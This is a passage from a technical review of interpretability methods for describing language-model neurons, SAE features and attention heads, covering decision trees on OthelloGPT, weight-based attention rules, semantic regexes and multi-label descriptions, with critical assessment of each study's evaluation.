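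The balanced samples also make it harder to compare Zhang's trees with the earlier ones. Zhang argues that neurons with several meanings limited Singh and colleagues' trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit. But an F1 for predicting whether a feature is on is not comparable with an R² for predicting how active a neuron is. Zhang's trees also had more facts, more questions and a smaller board. A fair test would train trees in the same way on the neurons and the features of one network.

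To find out why single trees failed for some features, Zhang trained a random forest for each feature, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. If only the forest does well, the facts are sufficient and the single tree is too simple, but if both fail, the list of facts probably lacks something. Both exceeded an F1 of 0.9 for about 70% of features. Among SAE features, both failed for 20.0% and only the forest succeeded for 7.7%, so missing facts were the larger problem. Among transcoder features, the shares were 13.1% and 13.3%, which does not support Zhang's general conclusion that missing facts are the main limit. Both could also fail because a feature depends on more conditions than ten questions can check.

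Zhang also checked that some features affect the network's predictions. One layer 0 feature detects a last move on square 32, and another detects a last move on square 18. In a position where the last move was on 32, Zhang swapped the two features' activations. The probability of moves legal only after a move on 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six such experiments used positions from a single game, so they show that some features work as their rules suggest but not how many do.

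### Is the network really a set of rules?

A bachelor's thesis project cited by Singh and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the rules explain how OthelloGPT computes its board. The project listed rules for flipping discs, each with an end square, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and matched a neuron to a rule if its average activation was clearly higher when the rule applied. Then, at each move, it fixed every neuron in a layer at its average except those whose rules applied. In most layers, the network marked the right discs as flipped no more often than when all the neurons were fixed. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that the test left many of them unfixed. This is mild evidence, because the matching criterion was loose, the rules covered only flips, and a bug could have affected the result. Still, a neuron can fit a rule well without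 the rule explaining what the layer does.

The same project found that attention heads do much of the colour tracking. They roughly average a disc's colour over previous moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped it. This approximation matched the attention layers' output on 82% of occupied squares. Singh and colleagues' trees use rules about the current board, so they could not express an average over past moves, and the researchers place such mechanisms outside the scope of their method.

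The trees may also make the network look more like a collection of local rules than it is. A tree cannot state a rule that applies anywhere on the board, so a general mechanism would show up as many separate local rules. The trees treat "D1 is theirs" and "D2 is theirs" as unrelated facts, but Lee and colleagues found that the network's representations of these facts have common parts. A probe that combines one vector for each square with one for each colour read the board with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many numbers as separate probes. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT actually computes with these common parts. Some of its rules do seem to be local, since neuron 421 does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

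Researchers also disagree about how fully networks trained on Othello represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they learn the board's layout, partly because the models' internal representations were very similar. Zhang cites this paper for the opposite view, that the network relies on local heuristics. Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label and trained the networks on a few examples. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708.

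Other Othello networks trained to output the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. If a network keeps only enough information about the board to find legal moves, some of its neurons may respond to facts such as "C0 is a legal move", which a tree can express only through a long list of squares. If so, good descriptions may need to use facts beyond the contents of the squares.

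### What could replace the board in ordinary text

Trees could be useful wherever software can determine the relevant facts exactly. In tabular data, each column is a known input, and *XNNTab* (2025) extracts rules for a network's features from such columns, averaging 2.4 conditions per rule. Source code is another promising case, because a parser can tell whether a token is inside a string or a function call.

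Ordinary text has no equivalent of the board. Software can reliably record a token's identity, its position and the tokens before it, but trees built from these features would, much like token-pattern graphs, fail to recognise a familiar meaning in new words. Concept inventories add facts about meaning, but people or models must label them, and any mistakes enter the tree's training data.

Researchers could instead use facts from inside the network. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the probes' readings of the board, and these did about as well as trees trained on the real board. However, the probes had been trained on the real board, so this method needs correct labels for at least some inputs. A tree could also test whether SAE features from an earlier layer are active. These features need no labels, but the tree's rules would be only as readable as the features' descriptions.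 The right facts may be hard to list even when everything is known. In a game with fixed rules and a 6 × 6 board, 700 handwritten facts were not enough to describe a fifth of Zhang's SAE features.

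## Rules for what attention heads look for

Attention heads in the Othello model combine information from many earlier moves, so decision trees over the current board could not describe what they contribute. Heads in a language model likewise draw on many earlier tokens. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe a head's output with rules about pairs of features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token. They find candidate rules in the model's weights rather than in activating texts.

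### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's internal vector by three tables of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get the token's query, key and value. To decide how much attention the current token pays to token i, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query and token i's key. This gives a raw score sᵢ, which the softmax function turns into a weight:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

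The sum covers the current token and all earlier ones, so the weights add up to 1, and raising one token's weight lowers the total weight on the others. The head's output at the current token is the weighted average of the values, y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. (Most models also divide the raw scores by a constant, which the paper leaves out.) Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

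### From an output feature to pairs of input features

Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of each head. Leaving out the SAE's offset, the activation of one of its features is ReLU(y · u), where u is the direction that the SAE reads for that feature. A second SAE, trained on the vectors that enter the layer, writes the vector of token i as a sum of features. Feature k contributes its activation fₖ(xᵢ) times its direction dₖ. Substituting this sum into the formula for the head's output gives

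y · u = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) × value-score(k), where value-score(k) = (W_V dₖ) · u

The value score is how much input feature k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The same substitution turns the raw score into a sum over pairs, with feature q at the current token t and feature k at token i:

sᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) × attn-score(q, k), where attn-score(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ)

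The attention score measures how strongly feature q at the current token makes the head attend to feature k at an earlier token. Both scores depend only on the weights, so software can calculate them without running the model. The derivation ignores the part of each vector that the input SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A pair gives a skip-gram rule if its attention score and value score are both positive. The paper's example is "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". When "speaks" comes after the name of a Canadian city, the head attends to the city and makes "English" more likely. The gap between the city and "speaks" can be any length, unlike in N2G's tries.

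One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small fires on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-scoring rule pairs "If" with "then", and that rule alone explains most of the feature's behaviour in the examples shown. Another feature fires in texts about cars, and describing it takes several rules joined by OR, including "vehicle ... sober", "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat".

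An absence rule involves a distractor, an input feature that draws attention away from the useful one and has a low or negative value score. In the paper's illustration, "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English", Montreal is a Canadian city but has the opposite effect. In a real case, a first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses, unless the address contains "twitter".

In the paper, "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119 for this feature, while "twitter" has 0.097 and −0.007. To see the effect of the softmax, suppose every relevant input feature has an activation of 10, and the text has ten other tokens with raw scores of 5 and values that don't affect the feature.

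| Token | Raw score | Weight without "twitter" | Weight with "twitter" | Effect on the feature at full attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "://" | 7.9 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Ten other tokens, together | 5 each | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0 |
| "twitter" | 9.7 | none | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| Total for the output feature | | 0.77 | 0.10 | |

Adding one token cuts the total from 0.77 to 0.10. Nearly all of the drop comes from lost attention, because the total would still be only 0.16 if the value score of "twitter" were zero. A distractor can therefore suppress a feature by drawing attention away from other tokens, even without a negative value score.

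Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over several tokens. Suppose a head gives the same raw score to the first token of a text and to every occurrence of "games", and ignores everything else. "Games" then gets half of the attention if it occurs once, two thirds if it occurs twice and four fifths if it occurs four times. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. A head can also compare two counts. If opening brackets have a positive value score, closing brackets have a negative one of the same size, and both get the same attention, the sign of the total shows which kind is more frequent. The paper has only a few examples of counting rules and no estimate of how common they are.

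### Finding the rules

The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. To reduce this number, the software takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores as keys. For each key, it takes the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

Friedman and colleagues ranked these pairs in two ways. The first method multiplies the attention score by the value score, using only the weights. The second multiplies each pair's attention score by a factor set to 1, calculates how fast the output feature's activation would change if that factor changed slightly, and averages this gradient over a small set of training texts. The gradient accounts for how active the features are and how much competition they face, but the resulting ranking depends on the texts as well as the weights.

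Both rankings assume that the features a head copies are also the ones that attract its attention. Friedman and colleagues describe a case where this fails, a feature that fires when the previous token is an adjective. Its attention would depend on position and its value on meaning. Keeping only the 100 highest value scores also leaves distractors off the list, so finding absence rules requires a separate search.

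### How well the rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on all the heads of GPT-2 Small, with 100 randomly chosen features per head. A list of rules predicts that a feature fires if, for any pair in the list, the query feature is active at the current token and the key feature is active at that token or an earlier one. For each feature, they used the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts on which it did not fire. The main text gives 100 texts of each kind per feature, while the appendix gives 150.

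Predictions improved as the rule lists grew, and the paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though it sets no threshold for "well". The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. Features in later layers had lower F1 and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input SAE's features may be part of the reason.

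The test is easy. As with Zhang's trees, the balanced sample raises the scores, and a rule that always predicted firing would have an F1 of 0.67. Randomly chosen texts that do not activate the feature also rarely resemble those that do, which favours recall over precision, according to the paper's appendix. The scoring counts precision as 1 when a list predicts no firing, which inflates the scores of short lists. A harder test would include texts that contain "If" and "then" but do not activate the feature.

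### How common distractors are

The paper gives several frequencies for absence rules. According to the abstract, over a fourth of first-layer features have such a rule. The introduction, in a sentence about the first layer, gives the share of skip-gram features with at least one distractor as over a third. This figure may be higher because it leaves out features that no skip-gram rule fits. According to the results section, the majority of skip-gram features across the model have a distractor, and the share rises in later layers. Of the texts that contain a feature's skip-gram pattern, 5% to 25% also contain its distractor.

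The first three figures come from a lenient test. For each output feature, the software takes the key with the highest value score and the query with the highest attention score for that key. It then looks for a distractor, meaning any other input feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, one can turn up by chance. If half of all value scores are negative and three features attract more attention than the key, the probability that at least one counts as a distractor is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. The test also ignores activations, so a distractor might be too weakly active in real text to draw much attention.

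Two further results are better evidence. Output features had lower average activations on texts with the distractor than on texts with only the skip-gram pattern. To test the effect directly for first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues found the token that most strongly activates each distractor and added one to four copies of it to the beginning of texts that contain the pattern. The output feature's activation fell further with each copy.

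The insertion test shows that extra tokens can suppress these features, but a control that inserted unrelated words would have made the test stronger, because any extra token takes some attention and shifts the position of the rest. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues included such a control in a similar experiment on image networks (*What is Missing?*, 2026). For each channel in a network's last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

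Hesse and colleagues also pasted in the concepts that Mu and Andreas's search had joined to a neuron's formula with NOT, and these lowered activations no more than random patches did. An absence rule is a stronger claim than a NOT in such a formula, because it means that the concept suppresses the feature, not just that the neuron is inactive where the concept occurs.

### Do activating examples hide these rules?

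Friedman and colleagues argue that people and explainer models that look only at activating examples will miss absence and counting rules. This is plausible for the web-address feature. Its top examples would be ordinary addresses, so a reader would label it "end of a web address" and have no reason to suspect that "twitter.com" is an exception. Hesse and colleagues found the same problem in images, where the most activating patches showed what a channel detects but not what suppresses it.

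*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to years. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number, and the head attends from the second part to the first. The example texts were consistent with a rule covering all of these years, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

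None of this shows how often readers are misled. The paper on rules did not ask people or explainer models to describe its features, so it offers no comparison between the rules and prose labels. The objection also applies mainly to lists of activating texts. A display that placed "twitter.com" beside "cnbc.com", as the paper does, would make the exception easy to see. It is hard to know which near miss to include, but the weights help by supplying "twitter" as a candidate before anyone has seen it fail. It is unclear how much the exception matters in practice. If 5% to 25% of matching texts contain a distractor, a rule that ignored distractors would be wrong for this reason on at most that share of them.

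### What a list of pairs leaves out

Each rule pairs one feature at the current token with one at an earlier token, but the raw attention score is a sum over many such pairs. Friedman and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a pair of features for "If" and "then" raises the score, but a pair of position features cancels the increase when the two words are far apart. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores on individual prompts into contributions from feature pairs and found real cases where several pairs contributed. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued with "Sue". One pair matched "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and another matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. A list of rules joined by OR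 could include both pairs, but it would not record that their effects add up.

A list of pairs also cannot state a general relation. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from a country to places outside it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from the country and one foreign city, and the country's token attended most to the foreign city in 98% of them. A person can state this pattern in one sentence, but skip-gram rules would need a separate entry for each combination of country and city unless some input feature already represented the relation. Even that one sentence is incomplete, because many of the head's real examples did not clearly fit it.

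The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a token. In later layers, the input features themselves need descriptions. Friedman and colleagues suggest replacing each one with the rules that produce it, which would give longer patterns such as "[a] ... [b] ... [c]". This works in principle for an attention-only model, but GPT-2 Small also has feed-forward layers, and leaving them out makes the descriptions approximate and incomplete.

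The output feature has no formal description either. A rule such as "Vancouver ... speaks → English" ends in a word, but the extracted rules end in an SAE feature, and the paper uses examples to show what that feature represents. The rules therefore give a better account of when a feature fires than of what it does next. Other ways of dividing the model may give better rules. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

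### Other descriptions from weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe what a head writes after attending to a token, rather than which tokens it attends to. They multiply a head's weights by the model's token vectors to get a score for every pair of tokens, where a high score means that attending to the first token promotes the second. They count a head as implementing a known relation, such as country to capital, if the right capital is among the top-scoring tokens for its country in at least 15% of pairs.

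In Llama 3.1 8B, these scores correlated with the heads' behaviour at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. In a test of one model, removing the heads that the method linked to capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. GPT-4o could describe the main operations of 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B from the strongest entries in their tables. But the tables don't show where a head attends. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

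*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses much the same attention scores as Friedman and colleagues, but classifies features instead of writing rules. It applies a softmax to the scores between one query feature and every key feature, as if all the keys were present at once. A feature is a "query specialist" if its top ten keys would get over 95% of its attention in some head. It is a "key hub" if its top ten queries would give it over 25% of their attention on average. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, switching off a query specialist changed its head's attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a similar feature, depending on the test. For key hubs, the median was 9 to 37 times.

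These results show that weights can identify features that steer attention, but the labels are less informative than rules. "Query specialist" doesn't specify which tokens the feature attends to, and neither label predicts whether a feature will fire on a new text. The simulated competition also differs from a real one, where only a few features are active on each token.

A head's weights show what it could do with any pair of features, including pairs that a sample of texts might miss. They don't show how often a pair occurs in text, so a pair with a strong score may rarely matter. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tested the five strongest pairs from each of 144 heads on three prompts, giving 2,160 cases. In the clearest case, which it examines in detail, removing the query half of the pair moved the head's attention sharply to the first token. This confirms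 one pair on one prompt and leaves open how many of the other cases showed any effect.

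## Structured languages and fixed records

Token-pattern graphs match only exact tokens, and formulas can use only concepts that someone has marked in the data. Boggust and colleagues designed semantic regexes, a formal language that can refer to an exact string or to any category of meaning the explainer model can name. They developed it by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added an element whenever the language could not express a recurring pattern, and stopped once it could describe every feature they examined.

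### The parts of a semantic regex

Semantic regexes are named after regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. Each one contains at least one of three primitives, which match text.

| Primitive | Example | What the example matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color" and its other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
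| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |

Four modifiers combine or restrict the primitives. Adjacent elements form a sequence, so `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow". A vertical bar means "or". A question mark makes the element before it optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context limits the match to one topic. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

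Here are three labels from the paper with their translations. The first and third labels are shortened.

| Prose label | Semantic regex |
| --- | --- |
| "expected to", used to indicate anticipation or prediction | `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` |
| the last name of a politician when it follows their title | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` |
| time durations associated with prison sentences | `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` |

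The third translation uses prison sentences as the context and durations as the field. The regex matches "30 years" in "sentenced to 30 years in prison" and nothing in "spent four years living in California". If the explainer had written `[:symbol years:]` instead of the field, the regex would miss "7 months of jail time". The explainer has to make such choices when writing a regex, but can leave them open in a prose label.

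The second translation loses some information. According to the prose label, the feature fires on the politician's last name, but the regex matches the title and the name together. The language cannot mark which part of a sequence the feature fires on.

### Accuracy against two kinds of prose label

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from each of three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. They compared semantic regexes with two common methods of producing prose labels, token-act-pair and max-acts. Token-act-pair is OpenAI's procedure with five passages. Max-acts follows Paulo and colleagues and gives the explainer 20 shorter passages with the strongly activating tokens highlighted. For semantic regexes, Boggust and colleagues adapted the max-acts prompt, adding a definition of the language and using ten passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the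 descriptions.

They used six measures. For clarity, a model writes new texts from the description, and the score reflects how much more strongly these activate the feature than random texts do. Detection and fuzzing are Paulo and colleagues' tests. For responsiveness and purity, a model judges whether texts match the description. Responsiveness measures how well these judgements separate activating texts from random ones, and purity is their average precision. For faithfulness, researchers amplify the feature or switch it off while the subject model writes, and the scorer checks whether the description better fits the text written with the feature amplified. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 Small and for the smaller of the two Gemma SAEs, which has about 16,000 features per layer.

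| Measure | GPT-2: token-act-pair | GPT-2: max-acts | GPT-2: regex | Gemma: token-act-pair | Gemma: max-acts | Gemma: regex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
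| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Semantic regexes matched prose on some measures but not others, so the paper's conclusion that they are as accurate as prose is only partly true. Its statistical test counts regexes as equal if they are at most 5% worse. By this standard, they matched both kinds of prose (token-act-pair and max-acts) on clarity for all three sets of SAEs, on detection for GPT-2 Small, and on responsiveness for the larger Gemma SAE. They beat token-act-pair on clarity for every set, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma SAE. They had the lowest average purity of the three methods for every set, and were well behind max-acts on faithfulness. So a model can write activating texts from a regex about as well as from a good prose label, but it is worse at using the regex to recognise them.

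The format may not account for the whole gap, because the explainer was given half as many passages as with max-acts. The scorer may also have misapplied the language, since it was given only a short definition. When Boggust and colleagues repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o, a more capable model, purity rose for both formats, but the gap between regexes and max-acts narrowed only from 0.13 to 0.12.

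Neither format is consistently cheaper. Describing every feature in the GPT-2 Small SAEs with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $65 for regexes, $54 for max-acts and $68 for token-act-pair.

### Shorter and more repeatable

Semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts labels and 55 for labels from token-act-pair, OpenAI's older procedure. The count for semantic regexes includes the notation, so `[:symbol 54:]` is 13 characters long, though only two of them are content.

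Boggust and colleagues also tested how consistently each method describes the same feature. They took five features per layer of GPT-2 Small and generated five descriptions of each, using a different random sample of activating texts every time. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for token-act-pair and 0% for max-acts. Identical descriptions make redundant features easier to find. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, two features in different layers both fire on "Advertisement". Their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

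The test counts only exact matches, which favours short descriptions in a restricted notation. Two 139-character sentences will almost never match letter for letter, even if they mean the same thing. A measure of similarity in meaning would be fairer to prose. Van der Ben and colleagues used one and found that prose labels can be quite stable. For one feature of Pythia-160M, labels from five samples of texts had an average similarity of 0.883, where 1 is identical, and most of them were about formal or technical writing.

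Similar labels can still get very different scores. The simulation scores of those five labels ranged from −0.316 for "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" to 0.707 for "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". Another feature got five nearly identical labels about algebraic equations (similarity 0.964), but their scores covered almost the whole range of the measure.

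Features with identical descriptions can also differ. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labeled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these fired in "algebra contexts" and others in "scientific contexts".

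A semantic regex could express this difference with a context, but the explainer may leave the context out because the prompt asks for the simplest and most concise regex that fits. Two features with the same regex are good candidates for duplicates, but a researcher has to compare their activations to be sure.

McCann proposes a test for this. A model would get one feature's label and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and would have to pick the text that matches the label. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, however accurate it is. McCann did not run the test on any features.

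### Counting parts to measure complexity

A regex has distinct components, so software can count them. `[:symbol left:]` has one component, and `@{:context political affiliations:}([:symbol left:]|[:symbol right:])` has three, a context and two symbols. Boggust and colleagues counted the components in the regexes of 1,000 features per layer in each set of SAEs.

The average number of components per description rose from early to late layers. Descriptions with a single primitive became less common, and combinations, especially sequences and alternations, became more common. Descriptions of later layers also used fewer lexemes and more fields. This agrees with earlier evidence from other methods that later layers represent more complex concepts. Getting the same result from prose labels would be difficult, because the number of words in a sentence depends heavily on the explainer's style.

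The component count measures the complexity of the description, which can differ from that of the feature. `[:field human rights legislation:]` counts as one component although the concept is abstract. A feature that responds to several unrelated strings needs a long alternation, so it counts as complex even if each string is simple. The rise in later layers could therefore partly reflect features that have more unrelated triggers or are harder for the explainer to summarise.

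### A study with 24 experts

Boggust and colleagues tested whether people understand the notation with a survey of 24 AI experts from their own organisation. They chose 12 GPT-2 Small features for which both the regex and the max-acts label were accurate. Each expert saw regexes for three features and prose labels for three others. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The experts had only a short explanation of the language and one example, and the survey took about ten minutes.

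The score for a description was the highest activation among the three matching phrases minus the activation on the near miss. A large positive score means the expert could tell what does and does not activate the feature. The average score was at least as high with the regex as with the prose label on 9 of the 12 features.

Some of the prose labels misled people with unnecessary detail. The label for the "expected to" feature added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future. One expert thought this was a requirement and wrote a sentence that mentioned "expected to" without predicting anything, intending it as a near miss, but it strongly activated the feature. Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Every expert who saw the regex, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, included "p.m." in their examples, while one reader of the prose label wrote about the evening and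 left it out.

Prose was substantially better for two features. One of them fires on days of the week inside full sentences. Given its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. Given the prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", they wrote longer phrases with higher activations. The regex was accurate but too short to show what a typical example looks like.

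The results are encouraging but don't give a reliable estimate of the difference. If the two formats were split evenly, about six people saw each description. The researchers also selected features that regexes describe well, so the study provides little evidence about other features. Another weakness is that an expert who wrote an unrelated sentence instead of a near miss would usually score well. Boggust and colleagues present the study as a source of qualitative insight. They also note that experts asked more questions about interpreting the prose labels than the regexes, which is evidence against the common worry that formal languages need special training.

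### Problems with the language

A feature can have several valid regexes. For example, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` correctly describes a feature that fires on "German", but the context is unnecessary. The rules also don't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit", so the explainer sometimes writes one symbol and sometimes lists both spellings. More rules would reduce this ambiguity but make the language harder to learn.

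Regexes can also be too brief to be correct. Boggust and colleagues found that `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. A reader would expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" as well. They suggest that subcategories such as `[:field musician.name:]` might fix this.

Language models make syntax errors when writing regexes and misread the primitives when scoring them. People make mistakes too. In the prompt that teaches the explainer the language, the worked example about prison sentences lacks a colon that the definition requires. A programming language would reject that expression, but a language model interprets these regexes, so nothing checks their syntax.

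Reliance on a language model is also the main difference between a semantic regex and a token-pattern graph. Software can check whether a text contains an exact string, but deciding whether "whale" belongs to `[:field fish:]` or whether a text is about politics takes judgment, and these tests used GPT-4o-mini for that. The notation makes the form of a description precise, but its categories are as vague as they are in English. Two judges could therefore make different predictions from the same regex, a problem the notation was meant to reduce.

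The language also has no NOT operator, so it cannot express that a word suppresses a feature, as the absence rules for attention heads do. Each element in a sequence must immediately follow the last, so the language has no equivalent of a skip-gram rule. A context can sometimes substitute for an earlier word, but only roughly.

Alternation works for components with only a few meanings. `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` describes a feature that responds to clothes and to the name Ernest. For some features, though, the explainer produced a long string of unrelated symbols under a vague context such as "syntax". Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the language does not solve this problem and suggest combining it with methods that separate a component's meanings first.

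Researchers have started to use the language elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses SAE features to defend models against prompts designed to bypass their safety training. It lists semantic regexes beside Neuronpedia's labels for 25 of these features. Its method for choosing the features uses neither, because of the limitations of current labeling methods.

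### One entry for each meaning

Another way to add structure is to keep the words in English and fix the form of the answer. The simplest record has one field for the label and one for the explainer's confidence. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) asks for a phrase of preferably two to six words and a confidence rating, and it bans vague patterns such as "xxx-related" and "xxx things". Readers can use the rating to set aside labels to which the explainer gave low confidence.

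For components with several meanings, the record can be a list of labels. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a component's activations. They convert each text into a vector representing its meaning and use k-means clustering to divide the texts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from its 20 most strongly activating texts. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but this method gave it separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among others.

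To score a label, the researchers have Gemini write ten texts that contain the concept, then compare the component's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the AUC, the probability that a text with the concept activates the component more than an unrelated text does, so chance level is about 0.5. The table gives each model's average AUC over about 60 components. The prose labels in the last column come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL. For the other models, they come from a method that also uses the component's effect on the output.

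| Components | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single prose label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column makes the lists look much better than they are, because the best of five labels will usually beat a single label. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five wrong labels still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label. The best label from a neuron's own list averaged 0.85, so at least one label in each list usually describes something real. But a reader does not know which one, and the average label in a list was no better than OpenAI's single label.

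Neither column measures coverage, the main advantage a list should have. If a neuron responds to three unrelated things, a good single label might describe one of them and a good list all three, yet both could have the same average AUC. A better test would check how many of the neuron's activating texts, and how many non-activating texts, fit at least one label in the list.

The lists did not help with SAE features, which are supposed to have fewer meanings. Part of the reason may be that the scoring formula gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature may be inactive on both the concept text and the unrelated text. This could explain why the average for Gemma fell below 0.5.

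PRISM always produces five labels, even for a component with one meaning, so it gave a neuron for units of time nearly the same label several times. Kopf and colleagues calculate the average similarity between the five labels and treat low similarity as a sign of several meanings. One of them also labeled the text groups for six components without seeing Gemini's labels and rated how varied the meanings were. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure, but six components and one rater are too few to establish much. PRISM takes about nine minutes per component on a high-end graphics processor, compared with nine seconds for a token-pattern graph on a much weaker one.

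*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of entries vary. GPT-4o first writes several long explanations of a neuron, then splits them into a list of single conditions, each a full sentence that begins with words such as "This neuron activates when". Software groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds of eight candidates and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

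The neurons' lists had on average 4.5 to 5.5 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the lists raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. This gain is relative to the same lists before rewriting, so it does not show that lists predict better than sentences. If the final scores came from the same texts used to choose among up to 40 candidates, some of the gain is also due to selection.

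A worked example in the paper shows how the method can go wrong. For one Llama neuron, the first explanations covered calculation, the beginnings of comments in code, and faulty code. GPT-4o split them into 16 conditions, which grouping reduced to six. Two of the 16 were about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six mentions calculation. One entry describes code with odd or missing content between double curly brackets. These brackets appear to be the method's own marks around activating tokens, so the entry probably describes the prompt, not the neuron.

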